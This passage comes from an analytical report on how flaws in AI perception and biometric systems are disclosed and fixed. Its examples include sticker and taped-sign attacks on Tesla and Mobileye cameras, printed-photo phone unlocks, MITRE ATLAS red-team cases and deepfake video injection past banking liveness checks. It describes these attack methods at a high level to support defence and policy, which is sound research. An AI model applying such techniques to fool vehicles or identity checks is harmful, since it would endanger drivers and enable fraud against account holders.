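*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes three attacks on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. An image on a television in front of the windscreen turned on the wipers. Stickers on the road (three, according to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*) led the car into the opposite lane. The third was a conventional hack, in which the team broke into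 the car's software and steered with a wireless gamepad.

Tesla treated the hack as a security flaw and said it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the team reported this research. It called the wiper test unrealistic and said it was neither a safety nor a security issue. Tesla said the lane stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. It announced no change to the lane recognition. The Register (2019) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praising the researchers' "solid work".

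Tesla is right that the driver is a safeguard, and a vandal could mislead human drivers by repainting the lines. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* cites experts who thought the sticker test fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. But Tesla's reply holds only if the driver notices in time, and it is weaker for any car that is supposed to drive without supervision.

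McAfee, the company that built the replica passport gate, published the second test in February 2020 as *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*. A small piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign made two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85 mph. A car whose cruise control took its speed from signs then accelerated, and the driver braked well before it reached 85. The effect seemed to occur only the first time the driver switched on the cruise control with a double tap of its lever, so a passing car would not necessarily speed up.

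Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers, made the cameras. McAfee reported its findings to Tesla on 27 September 2019 and to Mobileye on 3 October. Its policy was to wait 90 days before publishing, but it waited more than four months. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither planned to fix the existing system. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera handled these cases. McAfee tried one 2020 car, which read the sign correctly, but it called this testing very limited.

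Mobileye also argued that a person could have misread the altered sign, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. That is a reasonable point, but it is a poor defence of the car, because a person who reads "85" on a 35 mph road will probably suspect a mistake, and the cruise control did not check for one.

Fortune (2020) reports that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, so by the time of the test the two companies were no longer developing the system together. Newer cameras do not help people who still drive 2016 cars. Tesla could perhaps have sent those cars an update that stopped the cruise control from taking its speed from signs, much as Microsoft later dropped sign-in in the dark.

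### Published attacks on current cars

McAfee tried one kind of alteration on one generation of camera. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published academic attacks would work on newer cars from several makers. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. They studied hiding attacks, in which a sticker stops the car from detecting a sign, and chose the three published methods that, in physical tests, had worked on research systems other than the ones they were designed to fool.

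None of the three original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. They calculated each attack on two research models and applied it to stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car reads both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and research model. The researchers tested each combination by driving past the sign three times in an empty rooftop car park.

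Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three drives, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. The method with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, though its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle. Both successful attacks were against stop signs on the same car model, which still read the speed limit signs correctly.

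Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove on. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might register it, but an attacker trying to make the car detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once.

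Suppose there are $n$ such moments on the approach, and the attack works at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hiding})=p^{\,n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{false sign})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack has an 80% chance of working in each of six independent views, it hides a sign in all six 26% of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one over 99.9% of the time. Successive views of one sign are not independent, so the true difference is probably smaller. In the researchers' calculations on research models, taking memory of earlier detections into account reduced the average success rate of hiding attacks from 39% to 13%.

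Memory can't explain all the results, however. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop signs had it, so other differences between the cars' systems must have mattered too.

The result is good evidence that an attack's high success rate on research models does not predict its success on a car, but weaker evidence that current cars are safe from altered signs. The researchers tested in bright sunshine at 5 mph and did not try false signs on the cars, which they expect, from their calculations, to work better. They also didn't test attacks like McAfee's, which make a car mistake one sign for another. Their estimate that the findings apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023 is too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

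The researchers informed all four manufacturers. Under an agreement with the companies, they listed five models without revealing which four they had tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Owners of these models therefore can't find out whether theirs is the one that missed the stop signs. The researchers don't mention a repair in their account of the disclosure, so owners also don't know whether the problem persists.

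### A photograph of the phone's owner

Consumer organisations test phones to advise shoppers and name the ones that fail. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that Which?, a British consumer organisation, had tested 208 phones since October 2022. A printed photograph of the owner unlocked 133 of them, or 64%.

Which? first published such results in 2023, when 19 of 48 phones failed, according to its *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*. The failure rate was 53% for 2023 as a whole, 72% for 2024 and 63% for 2025. These changes may partly reflect which models Which? happened to choose, but the failure rate in a Dutch test also rose over a longer period. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that 92 of the 133 phones tested failed, or 69%, up from 43% three years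 earlier. The two organisations probably tested many of the same models, so their results are not fully independent.

Most of the phones that failed take a flat picture and can't measure depth. Apple's Face ID is much harder to fool because it projects thousands of invisible dots to map the face in three dimensions. Expensive phones can also fail. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* lists the Oppo Find X9 Pro, which costs over £1,000, among those that did.

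A thief who unlocks one of these phones can read messages and use the owner's email to reset other passwords. Most UK banking apps and Google Wallet don't accept this weaker kind of face login and require a fingerprint or PIN, under Android's security classes (the section on standard tests covers certification levels). That limits the direct financial loss but doesn't protect the owner's email or photos.

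#### A flaw the makers already know about

The makers did not dispute that a photograph can fool their phones' face recognition. Honor said that 2D face recognition has technical limits and is meant for convenience. Motorola also described its feature as a convenience and recommended a PIN, password or pattern for better protection. Fairphone pointed out that Android blocks the feature from financial apps, and said it was reviewing the wording of its warnings. OnePlus said users must read a statement before turning the feature on. Oppo and Nothing gave no comment for publication.

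Honor's explanation is only partly convincing. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 also use flat pictures, but Speight reports that they use machine learning to meet Android's highest security class. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones failed and the S26 series passed. So phones without depth sensors can at least resist a printed photograph, though this may be too expensive for the cheapest models.

Which? demanded better warnings as well as better security. It considers a warning adequate only if the warning appears in the main setup process, not behind a "learn more" link, and clearly states that a photograph or a similar-looking person could unlock the phone. The OnePlus statement mentions people and objects that look like the owner, which is vaguer than saying that a photograph might work. Phones that fail the test and lack an adequate warning can't receive a Best Buy or Great Value recommendation. Which?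 listed 30 such models in March 2026.

An embargo would achieve very little here, because the makers already know about the flaw and holding up a photograph is the first thing most thieves would try. The owners don't know, and many reasonably assume that face unlock can tell a real face from a photograph. The case for naming the affected products immediately is unusually strong, because owners who learn of the flaw can turn the feature off straight away.

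Publicly naming the makers has had mixed results. Warnings have improved since 2023, and Xiaomi gave one on 26 vulnerable phones. Samsung's newest phones pass, although nothing shows that bad publicity was the reason. But a larger share of the phones tested failed in 2025 than in 2023. This may be partly because Which? can still recommend a phone that fails if the phone displays a clear warning, and writing a warning is far cheaper than improving the camera or its software. If Which? refused to recommend any phone that failed, makers would have more reason to fix the flaw, but shoppers on a small budget might have few recommended phones to choose from.

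### Who received a repair

| Flaw | Who was told | Time to a fix | Products already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Hello, external cameras | Microsoft | 16 weeks | Patched, though CyberArk considered it incomplete |
| Windows Hello, infrared screen | Microsoft, Dell, HP, Lenovo | 28 weeks | Patched, with the loss of sign-in in the dark |
| Windows Hello, exchanged identities | Microsoft | No fix expected | Protected only with suitable hardware |
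| Tesla, lane stickers | Tesla | No fix announced | Drivers told to stay ready to take over |
| Tesla and Mobileye, altered speed sign | Tesla, Mobileye | No plan for the existing system | Unrepaired when McAfee published |
| Four current cars, hidden stop signs | All four makers | None reported | Unknown |
| Phones, printed photograph | The makers and the public | Some newer models pass | Owners advised to use a PIN or fingerprint |

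The two patched flaws differ from the others in that Microsoft accepted them as faults in its product and could fix them with software on hardware people already had. The danger of a flaw does not explain which ones were fixed. A car that ignores a stop sign can kill somebody, while CyberArk's attack requires a stolen laptop and special equipment, yet only the laptop owners are known to have received a fix. The infrared attack is the most encouraging example for facial recognition, because an update stopped it even though the weakness was in how the system judged a face.

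Tesla could also send software to its cars, and did so to fix the hack that allowed remote steering. It didn't patch the lane sticker attack because it relied on the driver to correct the car. The phone makers similarly rely on the PIN, and ERNW expected Microsoft to rely on Enhanced Sign-in Security. A researcher who gets such a reply has no patch to wait for. If owners can protect themselves, there is little reason to delay telling them, and even owners who can't are better off knowing which product has the flaw.

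## Red teams working with permission

When a cloud service rejects a fake, a researcher outside the company can't tell whether a good defence or an encoding error stopped it. An authorised red team can ask the system's owner, who can check the server logs. The owner is also less likely to dispute flaws it has paid to hear about. In return, the owner chooses what the team attacks, and the contract often lets it decide what others are told about the results.

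### From contract to retest

When a bank hires a red team to attack its face login, the two sides first agree on the scope: which versions of the app, which servers, which kinds of attack and which dates. A bank that doesn't know how good its own check is should keep emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone, in scope even if they seem unlikely to work. Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics told a conference that emulators "mostly don't work" against systems that look for injected video, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). But Lavermicocca and colleagues got past nine of ten age checks with software of this kind, perhaps because some of those services weren't looking for injected video.

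The bank also has to decide what it is buying. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), Allgrove distinguishes a penetration test, which looks for any way through the software, from injection attack detection, which examines the biometric data itself for signs of a fake. An app that does well on one could do badly on the other.

A client can give permission only for what it controls. A bank controls its app and accounts, but a specialist vendor may run the face matcher. If the team plans to send that vendor thousands of fakes, the vendor has to agree too.

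The team can use its members' own faces to attack accounts in their names, the faces of volunteers who agree in writing to a stated purpose and period, or computer-generated faces, which belong to nobody. It doesn't use the bank's pictures of customers, who supplied them to log in and did not agree to be targets. For the same reason, the team works on test accounts with little money in them. If the bank doesn't warn its fraud staff beforehand, the exercise also tests whether they notice the attacks.

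Stopping rules set out what ends the exercise early, such as a real customer's data appearing on the screen or a volunteer withdrawing. it-sa 365 (2024) describes an experiment in which Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, used a deepfake video to impersonate Jason Gault on LinkedIn. Gault had agreed to this for two days. In the video, the fake Gault announced an absurd project, and people believed it, including Gault's wife. Some offered money, and one offered a well-paid sponsorship contract. Gault rang from his holiday to say that things were getting out of hand, and Moore ended the experiment shortly afterwards. A good stopping rule also has to cover people like those who offered money, because they had not consented to take part.

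During the attack the team records every attempt, including the failures, with the time, the app version, the match threshold and any scores the service returned. The bank's engineers can then find the same attempts in their logs and see which check stopped each fake. The team's report describes the flaws, ranks them and suggests repairs. Once the bank has made the repairs, the team should try the old samples again, along with new ones made by the same method.

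The contract also settles what the team may publish. It may forbid publication, allow it once the client has approved a draft, or allow the team to describe the method without naming anyone. A separate clause should cover whether the team may report a flaw to a component's vendor when other companies use the same component. If three banks use the same face check and only one pays for a test, the other two may remain exposed to any flaw the team finds unless the team is allowed to warn the vendor.

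### Ten steps to a wrong name

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, carried out an exercise against a commercial face identification service. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes such cases, dates it to 2020. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as AML.CS0012 and divides it into ten steps:

1. The team gathered information about the model.
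2. It got into the service through a valid account.
3. It reached the service's API, the interface through which a customer's software sends a picture and gets an answer.
4. It sent queries to the API to find out which people the model could identify.
5. It collected openly available data of a similar kind.
6. It used the data to train a proxy, a substitute for the model it couldn't see.
7. It calculated a visual pattern that fooled the proxy.
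8. It printed the pattern.
9. It placed the print in the physical surroundings that the system was watching.
10. The service misidentified its subject in the way the team intended.

An intruder might take the first three steps against any online service. Steps four to seven are possible only because the target is a trained model, and they depend on transfer, meaning that an attack built against one model also works against another.

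For the seventh step, the team used a method called expectation over transformation. It resembles the calculation behind Sharif and colleagues' glasses, but the attacker averages over random changes to the scene, such as a new angle or different light, instead of over a set of photographs.

The ordinary steps made the calculation possible. Until the team had the list of identities from step four, it could not know which wrong names the service could return. In another of MITRE's cases, AML.CS0010, a red team relied even more on ordinary intrusion. It used a valid account to enter a network, found the file containing the model along with its training data, and copied both. This turned a black-box problem into a white-box one, because the team could now calculate its attack on the real model instead of hoping that one would transfer from a substitute.

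The vendor could also break the chain at several steps. It could reveal less about whom the system recognises, or watch for accounts that send odd queries, and neither requires retraining. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* gives MITRE's summary, in which MITRE stresses this mixture of traditional and machine learning techniques.

The case is weak evidence of how easily such services fail, because MITRE doesn't publish the number of attempts, the success rate or the match threshold. A team that succeeded once in 200 tries could have written the same ten steps. The exercise shows that a printed pattern calculated on a substitute model can fool a commercial service, which most laboratory studies never tried. MITRE also doesn't explain whose account the team used or whether the vendor had agreed, so we can only infer that the team had permission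 from the words "red team".

In MITRE's *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Mikel Rodriguez, who oversaw decision science research there, argued that red teams should base their recommendations on quantitative evidence. He complained that much of the existing evidence came from academic measures that don't always matter in real operations. MITRE may have given the vendor proper figures, but it did not publish them.

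### What goes into ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. The July 2026 version of ATLAS has sixteen tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as reconnaissance or initial access. It lists techniques for achieving each one. A case study describes an attack as a chain of techniques, with a sentence or two about each, so a company can check at which step its own system would have stopped the attack.

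Companies and researchers submit cases, and MITRE adds its own. Some describe real crimes, such as a fraud on a foreign tax authority that cost more than $77 million (the section on records of real attacks covers it). MITRE (2023) also aimed to offer protected or anonymised reporting, because victims may otherwise refuse to talk.

Each case has a name, a date, an actor, a target, sometimes links, and a label, which is "incident" for a real attack or "exercise" for a demonstration. The "exercise" label doesn't mean that anyone gave permission. In one exercise, a researcher published a poisoned add-on for an AI assistant called ClawdBot, and sixteen people downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The researcher used the access only to warn them, but nothing suggests they had volunteered.

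The format also has no field for the success rate or for what the vendor did next. Some contributors put the vendor's response in the description anyway. One case, about stealing login tokens from chatbot applications, records that Anthropic and OpenAI closed the report as informational and that Microsoft did not think the attack merited a CVE number. MITRE's face identification case does not include a vendor response.

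MITRE also grades its techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, using "realized" for those seen in actual attacks. Preparing a physical object to fool a model is graded "demonstrated". That fits the lack of evidence, noted earlier, that criminals use calculated patterns.

### A vendor's red team

The second face case came from iProov, which has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells biometric identity checks, including the liveness detection that Lin and colleagues found it handling for Jumio. Its in-house red team attacked a phone-based "know your customer" check, which banks use to confirm who a new customer is. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the team used widely available face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to get past the liveness checks in a test environment and complete the identity verification.

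ATLAS lists the case as AML.CS0033 and dates the exercise to 2024. MITRE added it in November 2025, and iProov announced it in December. The attack defeated both liveness checks that require a movement and those that don't. MITRE describes the target only as a "mobile facial authentication service" and gives no links, number of attempts or vendor response, so outsiders can't tell whether the service belonged to a rival, a client or iProov itself. If there was a separate vendor, it had at least ten months to fix the flaw before publication, but neither iProov's announcement nor the ATLAS entry mentions a private report.

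iProov's announcement, as quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Identity Verification Provider iProov to Combat AI-driven Threats* (2025), was much bolder. It called the flaw critical and high-risk, "exposing users worldwide", and placed iProov alongside other contributors such as Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* notes that the company treats its inclusion as recognition that the danger now goes beyond presentation attacks.

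iProov is right about the general danger. Li and colleagues had already shown it on six vendors' live services, with success rates. But one success in a test environment can't establish how many users it exposes, and inclusion in a catalogue is not a measurement. The case is most useful as a description of an attack that other companies can test for themselves.

Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, was more careful about a similar result. Its red team tested Google's new selfie check, which lets people log in to an account or recover one. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection* reports that an employee tried twice to enroll synthetic faces in an account the company owned, and succeeded both times. Reality Defender acknowledged that it had not stolen an account or defeated every signal Google uses to spot fraud,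 and that another set-up might give a different result. It still concluded that companies need deepfake detection software. Testing on its own account protected other users, but the report doesn't mention permission from Google, so this was probably an outside test, even though the team calls itself a red team.

### The Glass Perimeter

In August 2026, Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo presented "The Glass Perimeter" at DEF CON 34, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. They had spent months attacking the face checks in banking and financial apps, with the targets' permission, and had got past every one.

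Most such apps contain a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that a specialist vendor supplies and the bank builds into its app. Accounts differ on how many apps and SDKs the two men tested. Strike's *DEFCON 34*, which one of the speakers wrote for a security company's website, gives seven authorised targets, eight liveness frameworks and four families of SDK, after more than six months of work. Laskov (2026), in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*, gives eight apps, five SDKs and eight months. Laskov was describing a Spanish-language recording released in early November, so the larger number of apps may include later work. That would not explain the difference in SDKs, which the two accounts may count differently. The speaker's own figures are the better guide to the August talk. In both accounts, every app and SDK was vulnerable to at least one method.

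Older methods, such as good prints and silicone masks, still worked, partly because vendors often relax their liveness checks to avoid turning away real customers in bad light. Deepfake videos also did well, and one set passed with a face match score of 0.94 and a liveness score of 0.96. Some of the SDKs included an optional deepfake detector, but it was switched off in the apps the researchers tested.

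The most serious weakness was in the architecture. Android keeps running programs separate, so that a malicious game can't read a banking app's memory, for example. Because of this separation, a face SDK can check for tampering inside the banking app but has to accept whatever pictures the rest of the phone delivers. An attacker who controls the phone can therefore replace the pictures before they reach the app, without tampering with anything the SDK can inspect. The researchers fed one app a synthetic video for 90 seconds, more than 2,600 frames, without detection.

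The hardest target shut down the team's tools every nine seconds, and the team tried more than seventy versions of a script before changing its approach. A result of 100% doesn't show how much effort each target took. A bank whose app takes experts months to defeat is better off than one whose app accepts a good print, although a criminal who buys the finished tool doesn't have to repeat that work.

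The general idea was not new to vendors either. *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK* (Wang, 2023), presented at the Black Hat conference three years earlier, described attacks on such kits. Android's developers already apply a stricter standard to the phone's own biometric unlocking. *Measure biometric unlock security* (Android Open Source Project) defines the path from sensor to decision as secure only if even an attacker who has compromised the operating system can't inject synthetic data into it. A bank's SDK usually gets its pictures from the ordinary camera, which has no such protected path.

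#### Who needed to know

The banks and financial companies had authorised the tests, so they presumably received the results. Neither Strike nor Laskov names the SDK vendors or mentions a report to them, so it isn't publicly known what the vendors were told.

Several parties could have acted on a report. A bank can switch on the deepfake detector today. It can also stop relying on the face alone, as the speaker recommends when warning against biometrics as a "single point of failure". An SDK vendor can ship its detector on by default. Moving the liveness decision to the bank's server would help against tampering with the verdict, but not against false pictures. Only the makers of phones and Android can provide a camera path that an attacker who controls the phone can't alter.

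Each of them could also plausibly decide that the flaw is somebody else's responsibility. Vendors differ on which parts of the path they are responsible for, as Allgrove told the conference where he discussed emulators. Some consider themselves no longer responsible for the data once the app has processed it. If a red team reports only to its client, the client has to work out who is responsible, and a bank has little reason to warn its competitors that they bought the same kit.

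### A station that agreed, and a bank

Jake Moore, the ESET adviser who impersonated Gault, presented a series of face recognition tests at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. One took place at Waterloo Station in London. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that Moore approached the station's security staff about a controlled test using Corsight, a commercial face recognition product. eGospodarka's *Czy można ukraść rysy twarzy* (2026), a Polish report, states that the operators consented and Moore connected the software to the station's cameras.

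Moore put himself on a watch list. With the video unaltered, the recognition system picked him out of the crowd and alerted the guards by radio. He then ran face-swapping software between the camera and the recognition system, replacing his face in the video with the actor Tom Cruise's. The recognition system raised no alarm. According to eGospodarka, he needed only one photograph from the internet.

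The operators' consent made this a better experiment because Moore could first establish that the system recognised him, so the later lack of an alert wasn't just a missed match. But he also had access to the video feed, which a wanted man in the station wouldn't have. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, concludes that it was "as if he simply wasn't there", which is true only for someone who has already got into the camera network. The test is good evidence that the recognition software did not check where its pictures came from, but no evidence that someone without access to the feed could walk past the cameras unrecognised.

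The operators could agree to the use of their cameras, but not on behalf of the travellers whose faces the software scanned while searching for Moore's. None of the accounts describes what happened to those scans. A written rule to delete them immediately would have been easy to add.

The bank in the same series had apparently not agreed to be tested. Moore altered the number and date of birth in a photograph of himself holding his own passport, generated a fictitious face, and used an injected video to pass the liveness check and open an account. He closed it immediately and gave the bank the details. In all three accounts of the test, the bank learned about it afterwards, and none mentions earlier consent. A lawyer friend had helped him stay out of legal trouble, but legal advice does not replace the bank's permission. This was an outside test, and riskier than most because it involved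 altered identity details and a real account.

It nevertheless led to a repair. WeLiveSecurity reports that the bank has since shut down that method. The bank had at least eleven months to do so before the conference in San Francisco, since National Cyber Security Show's *Facing reality* (2025), which advertised a talk by Moore for April 2025, described the bank test as already done. ESET has not named the bank.

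### Which results become public

Clients choose the targets, which could bias the evidence in either direction. A bank that pays for a red team probably cares more about security than one that doesn't, so the untested apps may be less secure. But a bank may hire a team because it already suspects a problem. The published cases can't show which effect is larger.

Publication adds another filter, because clients have an obvious reason to keep embarrassing results secret. They might be happy to publish a test that their app survived, but conferences rarely want a talk about an attack that failed. The speaker in Strike describes a harsh review board and a low acceptance rate at DEF CON. ATLAS likewise contains only what somebody chose to submit. So the public record probably includes too few failed attacks and omits some of the most damaging successful ones.

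Even without these filters, seven apps are not many. If a share $q$ of all banking apps were vulnerable, the chance that seven chosen at random would all be vulnerable is

$$P=q^{7}$$

If a share $q$ of all apps is vulnerable, the chance that the attack works on all seven randomly chosen apps is $q^7$, which stays above 5% until $q$ falls to about 65%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a third of all apps resisting the attack. The apps may also share code, and if we count the four SDK families instead of the seven apps, the same calculation gives 47%. The architectural argument is a stronger reason than the score to expect the weakness elsewhere, because it applies to any SDK that trusts the phone's ordinary camera.

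Automated scans can cover far more apps than a red team can, but they can't make seventy attempts on a single difficult app. The security company Ostorlab scanned 2,686 banking apps from 487 banks in 64 countries, and TechRadar's *Over half of Android and iOS banking apps have serious security flaws* reports that Ostorlab's scanner bypassed the biometric login in 35.1% of the Android apps. That figure doesn't contradict the 100% in "The Glass Perimeter", because the scanner looked for weaknesses in how an app uses fingerprint and face login, while Borgogno and Bernardo fooled the liveness checks themselves.

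Rodriguez of MITRE wanted a red team, independent of any one company or government agency, that keeps sensitive data secure but is open about the risks it finds. That would remove some of the commercial pressure, although the team would still need each owner's permission to attack a private system. Contracts could achieve some of this sooner if clients agreed, before the exercise, that the team may warn the vendor of any shared component and may publish the finding without the client's name after a fixed period. Red team companies could also publish how many face checks they attacked each year and how many they got past. These totals would include tests that otherwise go unreported, and if the company had dozens of clients, nobody could identify a client from them.

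## Standard tests, bounties and contests

A bank choosing among a dozen face checks can't pay a red team to spend months on each. It can ask the vendors for laboratory certificates, or look up a government evaluation that tested every product against the same fakes. Some vendors also offer money to anyone who fools their product, and a few organisers have run contests to attack such systems. These schemes differ in how much an outsider can conclude from the result, and in who finds out when a product fails.

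### Two error rates

Laboratories usually test liveness detection by the method in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). It defines two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the check accepts as live people. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live people that it rejects as fakes. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a check that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero.

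Laboratories calculate the APCER separately for each "species" of fake, which is a set of fakes made by the same recipe, such as silicone masks of several people. An average over species can be very misleading. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems that each face ten species. The first stops every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second stops 85% of attacks from each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time.

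If a laboratory published the attack success rate for every type of fake, attackers would learn which one to make. Publishing only the average would hide a system's weakness to particular fakes from buyers. The laboratory could avoid both problems by publishing the rate for the most successful type without naming it. The standard already defines such a figure for attackers of a given skill and budget.

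A third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), is the share of fakes that get through the whole system by passing the liveness check and also matching the victim. A lifelike mask of the wrong person therefore raises the APCER but not the IAPAR. NIST's 2025 rules for checking the identity of new applicants require an IAPAR below 7% for remote checks.

Android uses the same figure for phones. It sorts biometric unlocking into three classes, partly by how often fakes succeed: up to 7% for Class 3, the most secure, up to 20% for Class 2, and more than 20% for Class 1. Other apps can't rely on a Class 1 unlock.

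### What a perfect score proves

A limit of 7% looks lax beside the certificates that vendors advertise, which mostly report that no fake got through. But a laboratory can only make so many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that the test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

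$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 failures in a row, the true rate could still be about 1%. An attacker with 20 independent tries at that rate succeeds with probability

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

Real tests are about this size. FaceTec (2025), which sells liveness detection, lists a 2019 test in which the American laboratory iBeta made 1,800 attacks with six kinds of artefact, and none worked. If iBeta divided its attempts evenly, it tried each kind 300 times. Pooling all 1,800 attempts would lower the limit to 0.17%, but that limit applies to the average success rate across the six kinds, and an attacker will use whichever kind works best.

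NIST's 7% limit takes much less effort to meet. If 42 attack attempts all fail, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 7%. At a rate of exactly 7%, an attacker with 20 independent tries would succeed at least once about 77% of the time.

A mask that fails once will probably fail again on the same system, so 300 attempts with a few masks provide less evidence than 300 attempts with different masks. Limits on failed attempts apply to each account separately, so a criminal with photographs of 1,000 customers could try each account once and, at a 1% success rate, open about ten.

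### What a certificate leaves out

No laboratory can test every possible fake. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone could produce tens of thousands of species, or types of fake, and that testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations. Even then, the results would not apply to the next new material. Testers also differ in skill, so two of them might get different rates with the same species. A pass is therefore evidence only about how one version of a product handled particular fakes presented by particular people.

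The standard also covers only attacks presented to the camera, so the German vendor in the LiveBugger study could pass its laboratory tests and still accept most of the injected deepfakes. A buyer who sees "ISO" on a certificate could easily assume that it covers injection too.

Buyers may also misunderstand the levels on these certificates. Levels 1 to 3 run from photographs to expensive custom masks, and FaceTec attributes them to the ISO standard. *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*, by Paravision, a competing vendor, says that iBeta set the levels and pass marks itself and that they became a de facto standard. Paravision's account fits the ISO standard's stated scope, which covers how to test and report but mentions no pass mark.

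According to Paravision, iBeta requires a product to block every attack in the test (an APCER of 0%) but often allows it to reject up to 15% of genuine users (a BPCER of 15%). iBeta's website lists the products that passed but not their error rates. Many vendors don't publish their BPCER either, so a bank may learn that a product's BPCER is high from customer complaints.

The public list also doesn't show how many products failed, or how many passed only on a later attempt. Vendors pay for these tests, so publishing failures would probably drive some of them to laboratories that keep failures private. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logins without passwords, certifies biometric products through laboratories it accredits, and its certificates likewise identify only products that passed.

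Some secrecy makes the tests better. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can train their products on public collections of fakes, which makes a test with the same pictures too easy. An evaluator therefore has to collect new pictures or keep some hidden. This is a good reason to withhold the fakes, but not the number of attempts or the error rates.

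### A separate standard for injection

CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) is a European technical specification for testing defences against injection attacks. According to the British standards body BSI, testers alter the flow of biometric data and also check that genuine users can still get through. The specification excludes presentation attacks, which 30107-3 covers, and does not evaluate cryptographic hardware. A certificate under it therefore gives little information about the parts of a phone that could prove a picture came from a real camera.

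The international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is unfinished. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a first working draft in April 2025, and the standard was still a working draft in June 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*). Publication is planned for 2027, and iBeta has meanwhile begun testing against the European specification (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026). The new standard will probably weight attacks by difficulty, according to a preview by the European Association for Biometrics (Biometric Update, *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*). Another standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is at an even earlier stage.

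NIST has required protection against injection since July 2025, but has not set a pass mark. Companies that check identities remotely for US government services must use technical controls, such as detecting virtual cameras and emulators, to gain confidence that pictures come from a genuine sensor. They must also analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. If they use automated analysis, they must test it on available fakes and record how many it misses. The organisations that rely on these checks can ask for the figures, but the public has no right to them. NIST only recommends authenticating the camera itself, which would address the weakness that "The Glass Perimeter" exploited.

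The confidence calculation is less useful for injection attacks. In 2025 the laboratory BixeLab made 48 injection attacks on FaceTec's product, which rejected them all. By that calculation, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. But software behaves more consistently than a mask in changing light, so a product that detects an emulator once will probably detect it again. Trying many different methods therefore matters more than repeating each one. A new method that works once might work every time until the vendor changes something.

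### The government evaluations

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the most informative public comparisons. Its latest, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), tested selfie-to-document matching, document validation and liveness detection. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of the 16 matching systems met every minimum threshold and five met the stricter goals.

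Liveness detection did worse. RIVR tested six active systems, which handled the whole capture with real users, and 12 passive ones, which judged pictures taken earlier. It set a threshold and a stricter goal for each error rate. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the six active systems met at least the threshold for stopping attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. Eight passive systems were good enough at admitting genuine users, so most of the passive products were convenient but let too many fakes through.

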